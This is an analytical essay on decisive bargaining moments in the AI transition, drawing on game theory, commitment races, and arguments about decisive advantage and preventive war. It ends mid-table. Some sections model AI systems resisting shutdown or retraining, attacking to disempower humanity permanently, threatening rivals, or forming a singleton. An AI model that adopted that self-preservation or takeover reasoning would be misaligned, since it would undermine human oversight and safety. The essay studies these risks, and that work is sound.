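# Would the transition to advanced AI contain decisive bargaining moments?

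## What is a decisive bargaining moment, and why does it matter whether one is coming?

Artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most tasks would give great power to whoever controls it, and perhaps to the AI systems themselves. Some writers expect a *decisive bargaining moment*, a bounded encounter that fixes most of the later division of that power and that nobody can easily reopen. Others expect a long run of smaller dealings, none of which decides the rest.

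Suppose two powers are each about a year away from superhuman AI. They might meet for a single week, each able to wreck the other's data centres and both aware of it. They reach one agreement on who may build which systems and who gets how much computing power, and AI then develops so fast under those terms that neither gets another chance to change them. Or they might never hold such a meeting, and instead strike several hundred deals over ten years on chip sales, inspections and the legal standing of AI systems. A side that does badly in one deal could then win back some of what it lost a few months later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes something in between. The world would face separate major decisions, such as what rights digital beings should have and how to allocate resources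 beyond Earth, and would have to make them much faster than human institutions normally work.

A power that makes a brutal threat in the first year of the ten-year version has nine more years of dealing with people who remember it. In the one-week version, it may never face consequences for the threat. So whether a decisive bargaining moment is coming affects how hard the parties will push and whether the ordinary reasons for restraint will still hold when the stakes are highest.

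### Bargaining, commitment and the shadow of the future

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends on what the other chooses to do. Bargaining in this broad sense covers any attempt to settle a dispute over something both sides want, by offers, threats or commitments. It includes offering a concession, moving troops into a strategic territory, and pulling them out.

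Strength alone does not decide such disputes. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, starts from a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. At every point in that range, at least one side would concede more if it had to, and the other side knows this, so they cannot settle on an outcome by argument alone. They can settle if one side makes a *commitment*, a step that binds it to a later action and that others can believe. In Schelling's example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows of the bet can either take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. This fails if the seller does not know of the bet, or can pay the third party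 a small sum to release the buyer from it.

Commitments also vary in strength. In Dutta's formal model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), the power to commit comes from what a party would lose by backing down, which depends on what the parties have demanded. The model is somewhat reassuring, because bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) makes a more basic criticism of the whole approach, arguing that Schelling relied on microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and so misrepresented the actual bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam. That is a reason for caution in applying the theory to AI, where there has not yet been a decisive bargain to test it against.

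In a *one-shot* encounter, the parties have no concerns beyond the encounter itself. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, as presented in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Two players who cooperate get $3 each, and two who defect get $1 each, but a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Someone who plays once does better by defecting, getting $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get $1 each. Repetition can change this, because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Axelrod calls the weight that expected later dealings carry in a present decision the *shadow of the future*. It grows with the chance of meeting again and shrinks as the players discount later gains more heavily. On the western front in the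 First World War, soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the same small units faced each other for long periods and either side could have starved the other in return.

For cooperation to hold, the players must not know which round is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that nobody can punish a defection in a known final round, so both players defect. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In experiments with known end-points, however, people cooperate for a while, then learn to defect earlier as they gain experience.

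An encounter can be *effectively one-shot* even if the parties keep meeting afterwards. The two powers in the one-week version may share a planet for centuries, but the week is still effectively one-shot if nothing in those centuries can reward or punish them enough to change what they do that week.

### Three claims that can come apart

Anyone who expects an identifiable decisive moment is claiming that one encounter will decide most of the outcome, that the result will be final, and that the parties can tell before or during the encounter how much it will decide. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

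Suppose a chip maker signs a contract to supply one AI developer with most of the world's new computing power for the next two years. The contract may decide who leads the field, but it isn't final, because either company can cancel it at short notice, and neither company recognizes it as decisive, because both think of it as a purchase.

Finality can occur on its own, even in everyday situations like driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cities in which drivers race through yellow lights and hesitate on green, and others in which they slow down on yellow and start promptly on green. Either habit persists because a driver who breaks it risks a collision. The second habit lets more cars through, but far more cities have the first and cannot get rid of it. No single encounter produced that result, nobody noticed it happening, and little is at stake.

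The Cold War shows that people can believe they face a decisive bargaining moment when they do not. Early game theorists, many of them working for the US military, modelled the nuclear standoff as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium they found was a race to strike first. Their analysis caused real fear on both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were almost certainly mistaken, because the nuclear contest was part of a larger struggle for power and because it is far from clear that either superpower ranked destroying the other as its best outcome. The false alarm was still dangerous, since a party that wrongly believes it faces the decisive encounter may act on that belief.

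The Spanish conquests in America look like a case of two claims without the third. Readers debated the conquests in the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 forum post by KatjaGrace about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One reader pointed to a few hundred men who defeated empires of millions. Another answered that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers, wrongly assuming that they would keep a favoured position afterwards. These are only forum comments, but if the second reader is right, many of the people who decided the outcome for centuries did not know what they were deciding.

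If both parties see a decisive encounter coming, it may work like the known last round of a repeated game, and the earlier rounds would then do less to keep either one honest. Parties who don't see it coming might behave with their usual, greater caution.

A decisive bargaining moment is distinct from two related terms in the AI literature. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff usually means one lasting weeks or months and a slow one years or decades, but the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts a fast takeoff at perhaps days or even hours. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what is enough depends on the circumstances, since technology sufficient to conquer the world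 in the year 1000 might not be today, and that domination may take much more than the ability to destroy. An actor with such an advantage might not need to bargain, but two actors who each expect the other to gain it soon have a strong reason to bargain or fight beforehand.

### The commitment race

If commitment wins bargains, everyone wants to commit first. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents are both bullies and cowards if they choose purely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to yield and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they yield to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

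Committing "first" here depends less on timing than on what each agent knows. An agent that has learned of another's commitment will adapt to it, so each has a motive to commit before it learns much about the other. But an agent is also most likely to commit to something foolish when it knows little about the other.

Kokotajlo's example is two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both respectable mathematical definitions of a fair split. Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of computing power, of which the first can use all 100 and the second at most 50, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product of the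 two gains, which is 50 and 50. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each system the same fraction of the most it could hope for, here two thirds, so the first gets about 67 units and the second about 33. If the first has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they claim about 117 units between them. When they meet years later, each sees the other as the bully, and they end up in all-out war over a disagreement that more thought beforehand might have removed.

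Schelling had described a milder version, in which two people bargain by letter, each is bound by their letter once they sign it, and the letters cross in the post. He added that fear of such a stalemate discourages people from committing. Kokotajlo grants that agents would weigh the value of thinking longer, but he worries that the incentive to go first would make them commit much too soon.

A party can discourage a greedy demand without racing. Say two parties are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second accepts with a probability just under five sixths, the first can expect just under $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more. But about one such deal in six collapses. The method also works only if the greedy party foresees this response before it commits, and a party in a hurry may not. Kokotajlo himself said he was not certain that the problem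 is a big one.

### What reputation restrains, and what it does not

People mostly do not bargain like this, and reputation is the usual explanation. Kokotajlo points out that even a purely calculating victim will not hand his lunch money to a schoolyard bully if he thinks that paying will bring much more bullying later. The bully holds back largely because he expects this refusal, which makes the threat not worth making. When a bully will deal with many other people later, onlookers can also shun him or prepare for him.

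The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions for reputation to hold a party to its commitments. The game must repeat, and the party's reputation must be worth more to it than anything it could gain by sacrificing that reputation in a single round. A society's treasurer might run off with the funds, for example, if they are worth more to him than his reputation. A decisive encounter over AI could fail both conditions, because the winner may never again need anyone's good opinion, and the prize may be worth more than everything later dealings could offer. The victim of a threat would also have less reason to refuse, since refusing can't deter later threats if there won't be any. Both sides then have reason to make firm commitments early.

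However, repeated interaction doesn't guarantee restraint. *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 2006) opens with the example of a chain store with outlets in 20 markets that considers fighting the first rival to enter, at a loss, to scare off the next 19. The prospect of future rivals makes the store more aggressive. Kokotajlo likewise notes that early commitments can be advantageous even in repeated games where reputation matters a great deal. Repeated encounters make restraint possible, but whether the parties show it depends on the reputation they want.

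The bargaining parties also have some control over how many encounters they have. Two people who have each promised a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other pays, may both be tempted to cheat. Schelling's remedy is to split the sum into small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one. He saw a danger in doing the opposite during the Cold War. If East and West settled every minor dispute and left only the "ultimate issue" of territories and armaments, they might be unable even to open talks on it.

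### Who might be bargaining

States are the most obvious parties to such a bargain. They can bind themselves through legislatures and public opinion, though Schelling thought democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in how well they can do this. Companies might also bargain with each other or with governments, over mergers, access to chips or control of a model. A company that expects many later dealings can stake its reputation on a commitment, which a private person often cannot do. Schelling's example is an insurer, which has to carry out its threats to sue so that they are believed after the next accident.

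AI systems might also bargain with each other, for their owners or for their own ends. Kokotajlo expects commitment to be easier for them, because a system that can change its own code can bind itself to carry out a devastating threat. He also suspects that reputation may restrain them less, partly because they may not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit a show of weakness.

Finally, humans might bargain with an AI system, for example over whether it will accept being shut down or reveal what it knows. The difficulty is making promises the other side can trust. Schelling observed that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise, because few people will lend to or contract with a party that no court can hold to its word. AI systems don't have this right today. Humans may also be able to retrain the system after it has kept its side of the deal, so it has little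 reason to trust them to keep theirs.

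## When does one encounter outweigh everything that comes after it?

A short calculation shows how large a prize has to be before reputation stops holding a party to its word.

Suppose two parties have an agreement and meet round after round. One of them can break the agreement now and gain an amount g, once. The other then treats it worse, which costs it L in every later round. Later losses count for less than present ones, so each round of delay multiplies them by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that covers both impatience and the chance that the dealings end early. The loss in the next round is worth δL today, the loss in the round after that δ²L, and so on. The whole series adds up to δL/(1−δ), so the party does best to keep its word if

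g ≤ δL/(1−δ).

With δ at 0.95 and L at 1, the limit is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the party will pass up a prize up to 19 times as large as its loss in a single round. At a δ of 0.99 the limit is 99, and at 0.5 it is 1. In Axelrod's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains $2 at once and then loses $2 a round if the other never cooperates again, so cooperation can last if δ is at least 0.5.

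### Large stakes and final stakes

All of this assumes that the other party will still be able to punish. Suppose that breaking the agreement puts the breaker beyond punishment with probability p, perhaps because the victim no longer exists or because the result is locked in. The expected loss is then multiplied by (1−p), and the limit falls to (1−p) times 19. The limit is 3.8 at p = 0.8 and zero at p = 1, where any gain makes breaking the agreement worthwhile.

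Large stakes and final stakes therefore threaten cooperation in different ways. A prize of 30 that carries no impunity is over the limit of 19, but the parties can bring in others who will also punish a breach. This raises L, and an L of 1.6 is enough. They can also hand the prize over in two instalments of 15, as Schelling suggested for the two donors to the Red Cross. Raising L does not help when a prize, even one of only 2, makes whoever seizes it immune to punishment, because they will never bear the loss. Instalments help in that case only if no single instalment brings impunity.

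The loser of a dispute over a trillion dollars of chip orders could retaliate the following year, but a few changed passwords might settle who commands an army of AI systems, and the loser might never be able to respond.

### Stakes that rise and fall

Even when more encounters will follow, the weight of the current one depends on how its prize compares with later prizes. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies cartels whose members cannot sign binding contracts, in a market with good and bad years. Every firm sees the current level of demand before it sets its price. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, they share the profit equally. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market for one period, so in a cartel of N firms it gains N−1 extra shares of that period's profit. The others then return to competitive prices permanently,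 and no firm makes a profit again.

The temptation to cheat is greatest in a boom, because a boom raises what a cheat can gain today but not the punishment, which depends on average demand in later years.

In an illustrative case, two firms each earn 5 in a normal year and 50 in a boom, booms come at random one year in ten, and δ is 0.8, which makes the future worth four average years. An average year brings each firm 9.5, so the future is worth 38. Cheating in a normal year gains a firm only 5, so neither is tempted, but cheating in a boom gains it 50, which is more than the future is worth. The firms can save the agreement by lowering their boom price until each earns 30. Cheating in a boom then gains a firm 30, which equals the value of the future now that an average year brings 7.5.

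The boom year is dangerous because it is unusual. If every year were a boom, the future would be worth 200, and a gain of 50 would not tempt anyone.

The cartel in this model never breaks up, because its members foresee the temptation to cheat and reduce it. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and the competitive price. Those firms cannot lower the stakes, and cooperation fails whenever demand passes a certain level. Parties to a high-stakes bargain over AI might face the same problem if they could only share everything or fight for everything.

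The evidence for the model comes from a few industries. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both in times of high demand, and to cement prices that moved against the business cycle. They use these facts to reject the common belief that price wars come in recessions, but they accept that one could build a model in which recessions cause them.

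They also assume that demand tomorrow doesn't depend on whether there is a boom today. The stakes in AI may instead follow a steady trend, which would change the result a good deal. If the stakes grow by 4% a round, L grows with them, and the limit at δ = 0.95 rises from 19 to about 82. If they shrink by 4% a round, it falls to about 10. Growing stakes are therefore reassuring as long as everyone expects them to keep growing. The temptation is worst at the peak, when a party believes that no later prize will come close to this one, as anyone who thinks they are in a decisive bargaining moment does.

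### When a small concession decides the rest

Sometimes a prize matters mostly because whoever gets it will be stronger in the next bargain. The political scientist James Fearon models this case in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), with territory as the prize. In each period, one state proposes a division of all the territory, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly and eliminates one of the states, and each state's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous period. A state that gains land today can therefore demand more tomorrow, and it cannot credibly promise not to.

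In most versions of the model, the weaker state doesn't fight at once, before it gets any weaker, because the stronger state asks for one slice of land at a time, each too small to be worth a war. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each slice is then c(1−δ)², where c is the damage a war would do to the state that gives way, measured so that holding all the territory for one period is worth 1. If c is 2 and δ is 0.95, each slice is 0.5% of the territory, so a state that starts with half the territory loses it all in about a hundred periods.

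No single step on that path is decisive. The losing state also concedes land more slowly than it would if land had no effect on strength. It takes twenty periods to give up a tenth of the territory, whereas it would otherwise give up that tenth at once and then nothing more.

The outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. If the effect is weak, the two states drift towards a rough balance from almost any starting point. If it is strong, the state that starts ahead ends up with everything or nearly everything. Close to the dividing line between those two outcomes, a tiny shift in territory can determine which state survives. A historian might call that shift decisive, but the states might well see it as a minor border adjustment, and they would still have a long series of real bargains ahead.

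A small concession can also be decisive immediately. Fearon imagines two states separated by a river, each able to defend itself only while it holds its own bank. If one gives up a strip of its bank, it loses its defences, and the other can then demand whatever it likes. A state may therefore prefer to fight rather than give up the strip. Both would be better off if the stronger state could commit to stopping at the river's edge, but it cannot. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example of such territory. The same can happen when the parties cannot divide what they want finely enough, so that even the smallest possible concession is large.

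In these cases, caring about the future makes war more likely, because a patient state gives more weight to the later periods in which it would be weaker. In the reputation condition, by contrast, a higher δ helps. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), a later paper by Fearon, also argues that a long shadow of the future can make cooperation harder, contrary to the usual view. It treats cooperation between states as two linked problems, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. If the terms will last for decades, each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

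In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call the general problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Paying an enemy may only make it a greater threat, so a government may prefer to fight. But if strength grows smoothly with wealth and the enemy can at least keep short-term promises, a series of short-term deals may preserve peace.

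Whether a concession of computing power would be decisive depends on how the extra chips would affect AI capabilities, which the two parties may not know. Suppose one AI developer asks a rival to let it have another 5% of the world's AI chips. If its capabilities grow smoothly with the number of chips, the rival can agree and still bargain effectively next year. If the extra 5% would let the developer's systems take over the research that improves them and pull far ahead, this could be the last concession that matters, and the rival might prefer a preventive attack to granting it.

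### When an aggressive demand pays

Even if an encounter is effectively one-shot, so that reputation counts for almost nothing, it doesn't follow that a party should demand as much as it can.

Suppose a party can accept an even split of 100, which gives it 50, or commit itself to demanding 80 and get nothing if the other side refuses. If the other side yields with probability q, the demand is worth 80q on average, which is more than 50 only if q is above 62.5%. Now suppose the demand also hurts the party's reputation, which lowers the value of its later dealings by 19 whether or not the demand succeeds (the value, given earlier, of losing 1 a round forever). The demand must then bring in at least 69 on average, so q has to be above 86%. If the stakes are a hundred times larger but the reputational loss is still 19, the party compares 8,000q with 5,019, and the threshold falls to 62.7%.

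So reputation stops mattering when the stakes are large enough. But the party still has to be fairly sure that the other side will yield, and the probability it needs never falls below 62.5%, however large the stakes.

After a refusal, a party may also lose more than the deal. If the refusal leads to a war in which the party loses 100, then q has to be above 83%, about as high as in the case with reputation. But unlike the value of a reputation, the losses from a war over AI would probably grow with the stakes. Fear of war could therefore still restrain the parties in an encounter so important that neither cares what anyone will think of it afterwards.

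The 62.5% figure, however, assumes that the even split is certain to be available, and the other side may be planning a demand of its own. Suppose both sides must choose simultaneously between demanding 80 and offering an even split. If only one demands 80, the other settles for 20, and if both do, they get nothing. Demanding 80 is then the better choice whenever the chance that the other side will offer an even split is above 40%. The threshold is lower than before because a side that offers an even split may now get only 20. If each side reasons this way about the other, neither can do better than demanding 80 six times out of ten. They then get nothing in 36% of encounters, and each averages 32, compared with 50 from an even split.

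Economists call this a Hawk-Dove game and use it to model the commitment race mathematically. Baliga and Sjöström study a version in which each side is unsure whether its attempt at commitment will work. They find that if attempts take few enough resources, the game has only one equilibrium, which always includes some chance of war. They cite the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s as a real case, where France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts to claim the land. By the account they cite, neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed after local commanders acted in ways nobody had foreseen, and then neither side could back down.

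### A single round between humans and AI systems

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model people and AI systems as players in a one-round game. The AI systems have goals that humans do not share, can reason strategically, and are moderately powerful, meaning they might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a fight. Each side either attacks, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals.

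| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, so anyone who concludes that humans and AI systems will fight has to explain why there would be only one round.

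Their main reason is that a limited attack would be foolish. An AI system that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and people who disabled a system temporarily should expect it to strike back. Each side therefore has reason to disable the other permanently if it attacks. In the terms used above, they assume that a successful attack has a p of 1. A peace treaty written as an ordinary contract would not help, because the victim of a breach would be unable to sue.

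The article also gives two other routes to a single round, neither of which requires a large or final prize. Software companies routinely replace old versions of their products, so an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's can expect to be shut down or retrained before long, which makes its δ low. Because it expects this whatever it does, the threat of legal penalties adds nothing, so L is also close to zero. Such a system might break an agreement over something quite minor. The company, however, will shut down many systems over the years, and the later ones may know how it treated the earlier ones, so it has a reputation to protect even if each system does not.

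The assumption that an attack would be final is open to doubt. If the systems are only moderately powerful, an attack may fail and the other side may survive to respond. The model also treats all of humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that millions of copies of one system would in effect act as one if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. That seems reasonable for the first such system, but it is less convincing for a world with several developers and systems with different goals, because an attacker who defeated one opponent would still have to deal with the others.

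Even a single round need not end in an attack. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent did so much damage that the attacker came away with 2,500 rather than 5,000. Each side would then prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other, which would make this an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that one could model the situation this way, or as a game of Chicken. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of the three to solve. Baliga and Sjöström argue that Hobbes, the philosopher most associated with the "state of nature", did not see it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their reading, he thought most people would prefer peace if they could be sure of it, and that they fight because they cannot tell who is dangerous.

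One of Salib and Goldstein's own variations also avoids war in a game with only one round. They give AI systems a basic legal right against deletion, which raises a system's payoff for submitting to human demands from 0 to 1,500. War would give it only 1,000, so it submits. They don't put much trust in this arrangement, because slightly different payoffs would undo it and humans cannot credibly promise to keep respecting the right as the systems become more capable.

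They recommend giving both sides a future worth protecting. AI systems would have the right to make contracts, own property and sue, which would let them strike billions of small bargains with people. An attacker that destroyed its trading partner would lose this trade even if nobody could punish it. In their table, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000. If δ is 0.95, future trade worth a little over 105 a round to each side would cancel that gain. Attacking would still be the best reply to an attack, so each side would need some assurance that the other meant to keep the peace.

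The remedy also works only if each side has something that the other wants. Salib and Goldstein think that people could remain useful for a long time even if AI systems become better at everything, since the systems' time may be so valuable that they would benefit from leaving lesser tasks to humans. Their argument excludes systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, though they doubt that every superintelligent system would be that strong. If such a system also needed nothing from people, it would lose neither trade nor safety by attacking, and the prospect of later dealings would give it no reason to hold back.

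## Why might control be settled in a single confrontation?

Several writers think AI could put one state or company so far ahead that it would need nothing from its rivals and could not lose to them. Some of them also think the others would have to come to terms with it, or fight it, before it got there. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up.
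2. A small lead in AI becomes a large one.
3. The large lead gives its holder weapons or economic power that rivals cannot answer.
4. The holder can then dictate terms to everyone else.
5. Rivals foresee this while they can still act, so they must settle or fight first.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, one party wins, but there may be no decisive bargaining moment, because the others may find out only afterwards that they have lost. A confrontation requires premise 5, and it can happen even if the first four premises are false, as long as rivals believe them.

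### From a small lead to a single winner

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published statements into three camps and calls the one that holds premises 1 to 4 the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect human talent to stop limiting progress once AI systems can do most AI research. Shortages of computing power or electricity might still slow progress, but AI could ease those too, for example by designing faster chips. Progress would then depend on how good the best AI systems are at research, so whoever has them would pull further ahead.

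The case for a decisive lead assumes that nobody steals the leader's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a well-known version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. But he also expects China to steal the key algorithms, or even a complete automated AI researcher, unless American companies improve their security very soon. A thief willing to be less careful could then overtake the developer it stole from.

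Bostrom thought a lead of months might be enough to take control, according to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*. The first system to become strongly superintelligent, or far more capable than any human, could use those months to deal with potential competitors and establish a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In this scenario, the leader never bargains with its rivals, who may not even know how far ahead it is. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

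Bostrom also distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post that tries to make his term more precise, argues that willingness should be part of the definition, because a weapon its owner would never use is hardly an advantage. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity, but a democracy would not.

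Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead in 1991.

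He also writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but the Gulf War comparison does not support this. At the same pace, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of military technology. He relies instead on the gap between AI systems at roughly human level and systems well above it, which rapid self-improvement could close in months. The first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, or direct a small swarm of drones that threatened every opposing leader, before anyone had used them to build a new army. This argument is far more speculative than the comparison with the Gulf War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what a US government project to control AI worldwide would have to achieve, and treats turning better AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from staying ahead.

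Aschenbrenner predicts a settlement as well as a winner. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept limits on its spread. He thinks they would agree because they would know they could not win.

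This offer is hard to time because it has to come late enough for rivals to accept that they have lost, but early enough to stop them from attacking in desperation. He admits in a footnote that there will be a limited window, before someone pulls away irreversibly, when everyone will have a strong incentive to disable the other side's computing clusters. The promise is also hard to believe because the United States, like the stronger state in Fearon's river example, could not bind itself to keep it.

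### Why rivals might act before the race ends

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the last premise with an analogy. If Russia hears that America will have nuclear weapons next year, it can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. If America already has them and knows that Russia will have them next year, it can use its advantage now or lose it. The essay applies the same logic to superintelligence, although the leader might be able to use its advantage without bloodshed.

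In the actual Cold War, neither country did any of these things. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* says that only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Both sides knew this would not last. Senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled at the expected number of deaths. The advantage may also have been smaller than it looks. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it.

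The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows that a temporary monopoly on a terrible weapon can end without a decisive confrontation. It is weaker evidence about AI if the leader's advantage would be permanent, because the Soviet Union could expect to catch up within a few years and so had less reason to try something desperate than a rival that could never catch up.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. Anyone who favours the race has to assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But then China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished. An attack could lead to nuclear war, but one with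 cyber or conventional weapons might also stay limited, and a state that otherwise expected to be permanently unable to resist the United States might take that risk.

They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
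- It might hide how far it had got. Rivals could still watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. This requires such a close contest that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

Weak security lets rivals keep up by using spies to steal the research, but better security doesn't solve the problem because it gives rivals more reason to attack.

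Katzke and Futerman also argue that the advantage has to arrive suddenly. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could develop their own systems and roughly keep up, or see who was going to win and interfere long before the end. A confrontation over a sudden advantage would therefore have to come before superintelligence exists, when rivals could only guess at what it would do.

They see the choice of whether to build superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, or assurance game, so they think states could avoid the confrontation by agreeing not to build it. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

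The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. It is low because Katzke and Futerman think that even a lone racer risks war, losing control of its own system and, in America's case, the end of liberal democracy. A government that thought it could manage those risks might put the payoff above 10, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of their examples, the United States decides to race because it thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster through loss of control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It would hold back if it also thought that racing had more than a 10% chance of starting an equally disastrous war.

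Aschenbrenner doubts that an agreement to hold back could last. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a lead of a few months in AI gives a decisive advantage, a state could gain that advantage by breaking the agreement and running a secret crash programme.

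### When fear is enough

A confrontation could happen even if nobody was close to a decisive advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage will be possible. But foreign governments might still fear that the United States would use one to threaten their countries' survival, which Patell and Guest call *trampling*. Some might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

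The United States could promise not to trample anyone, but Patell and Guest find that this promise is hard to make believable. Its behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with vastly more power, and its leaders or their aims may change by then. A state with a decisive advantage might also "outgrow the international system entirely", and other states' disapproval could then do it almost no harm. The confrontation would effectively be one-shot, and rivals can foresee this. Patell and Guest think the state would still have some reason for restraint, because leading an admired country may be more attractive than ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

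Sacrifices made to show goodwill do not help much either. A state that plans to dominate the others has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful state does, so it would make the same sacrifices. Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements that punish only a breach, such as a state placing assets in escrow and losing them if it breaks its promise. To deter a breach, though, the assets would have to be worth more to the state than world domination.

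They are more optimistic about rivals who are unsure what will happen. Such a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample anyone. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it held, it would put its risk of being trampled at 12.5%. If an American promise of restraint cut the last probability to 20%, the total risk would fall to 5%. That might make war look worse than waiting, even if the rival didn't fully trust the promise. The promise may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

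If rivals' beliefs alone can produce a confrontation, arguing that one is coming may help bring it about. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that the series *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous international rivalry it describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national security.

The authors therefore need different premises and predict different things:

| Author | Premises needed | Prediction |
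|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1 to 4 | A winner |
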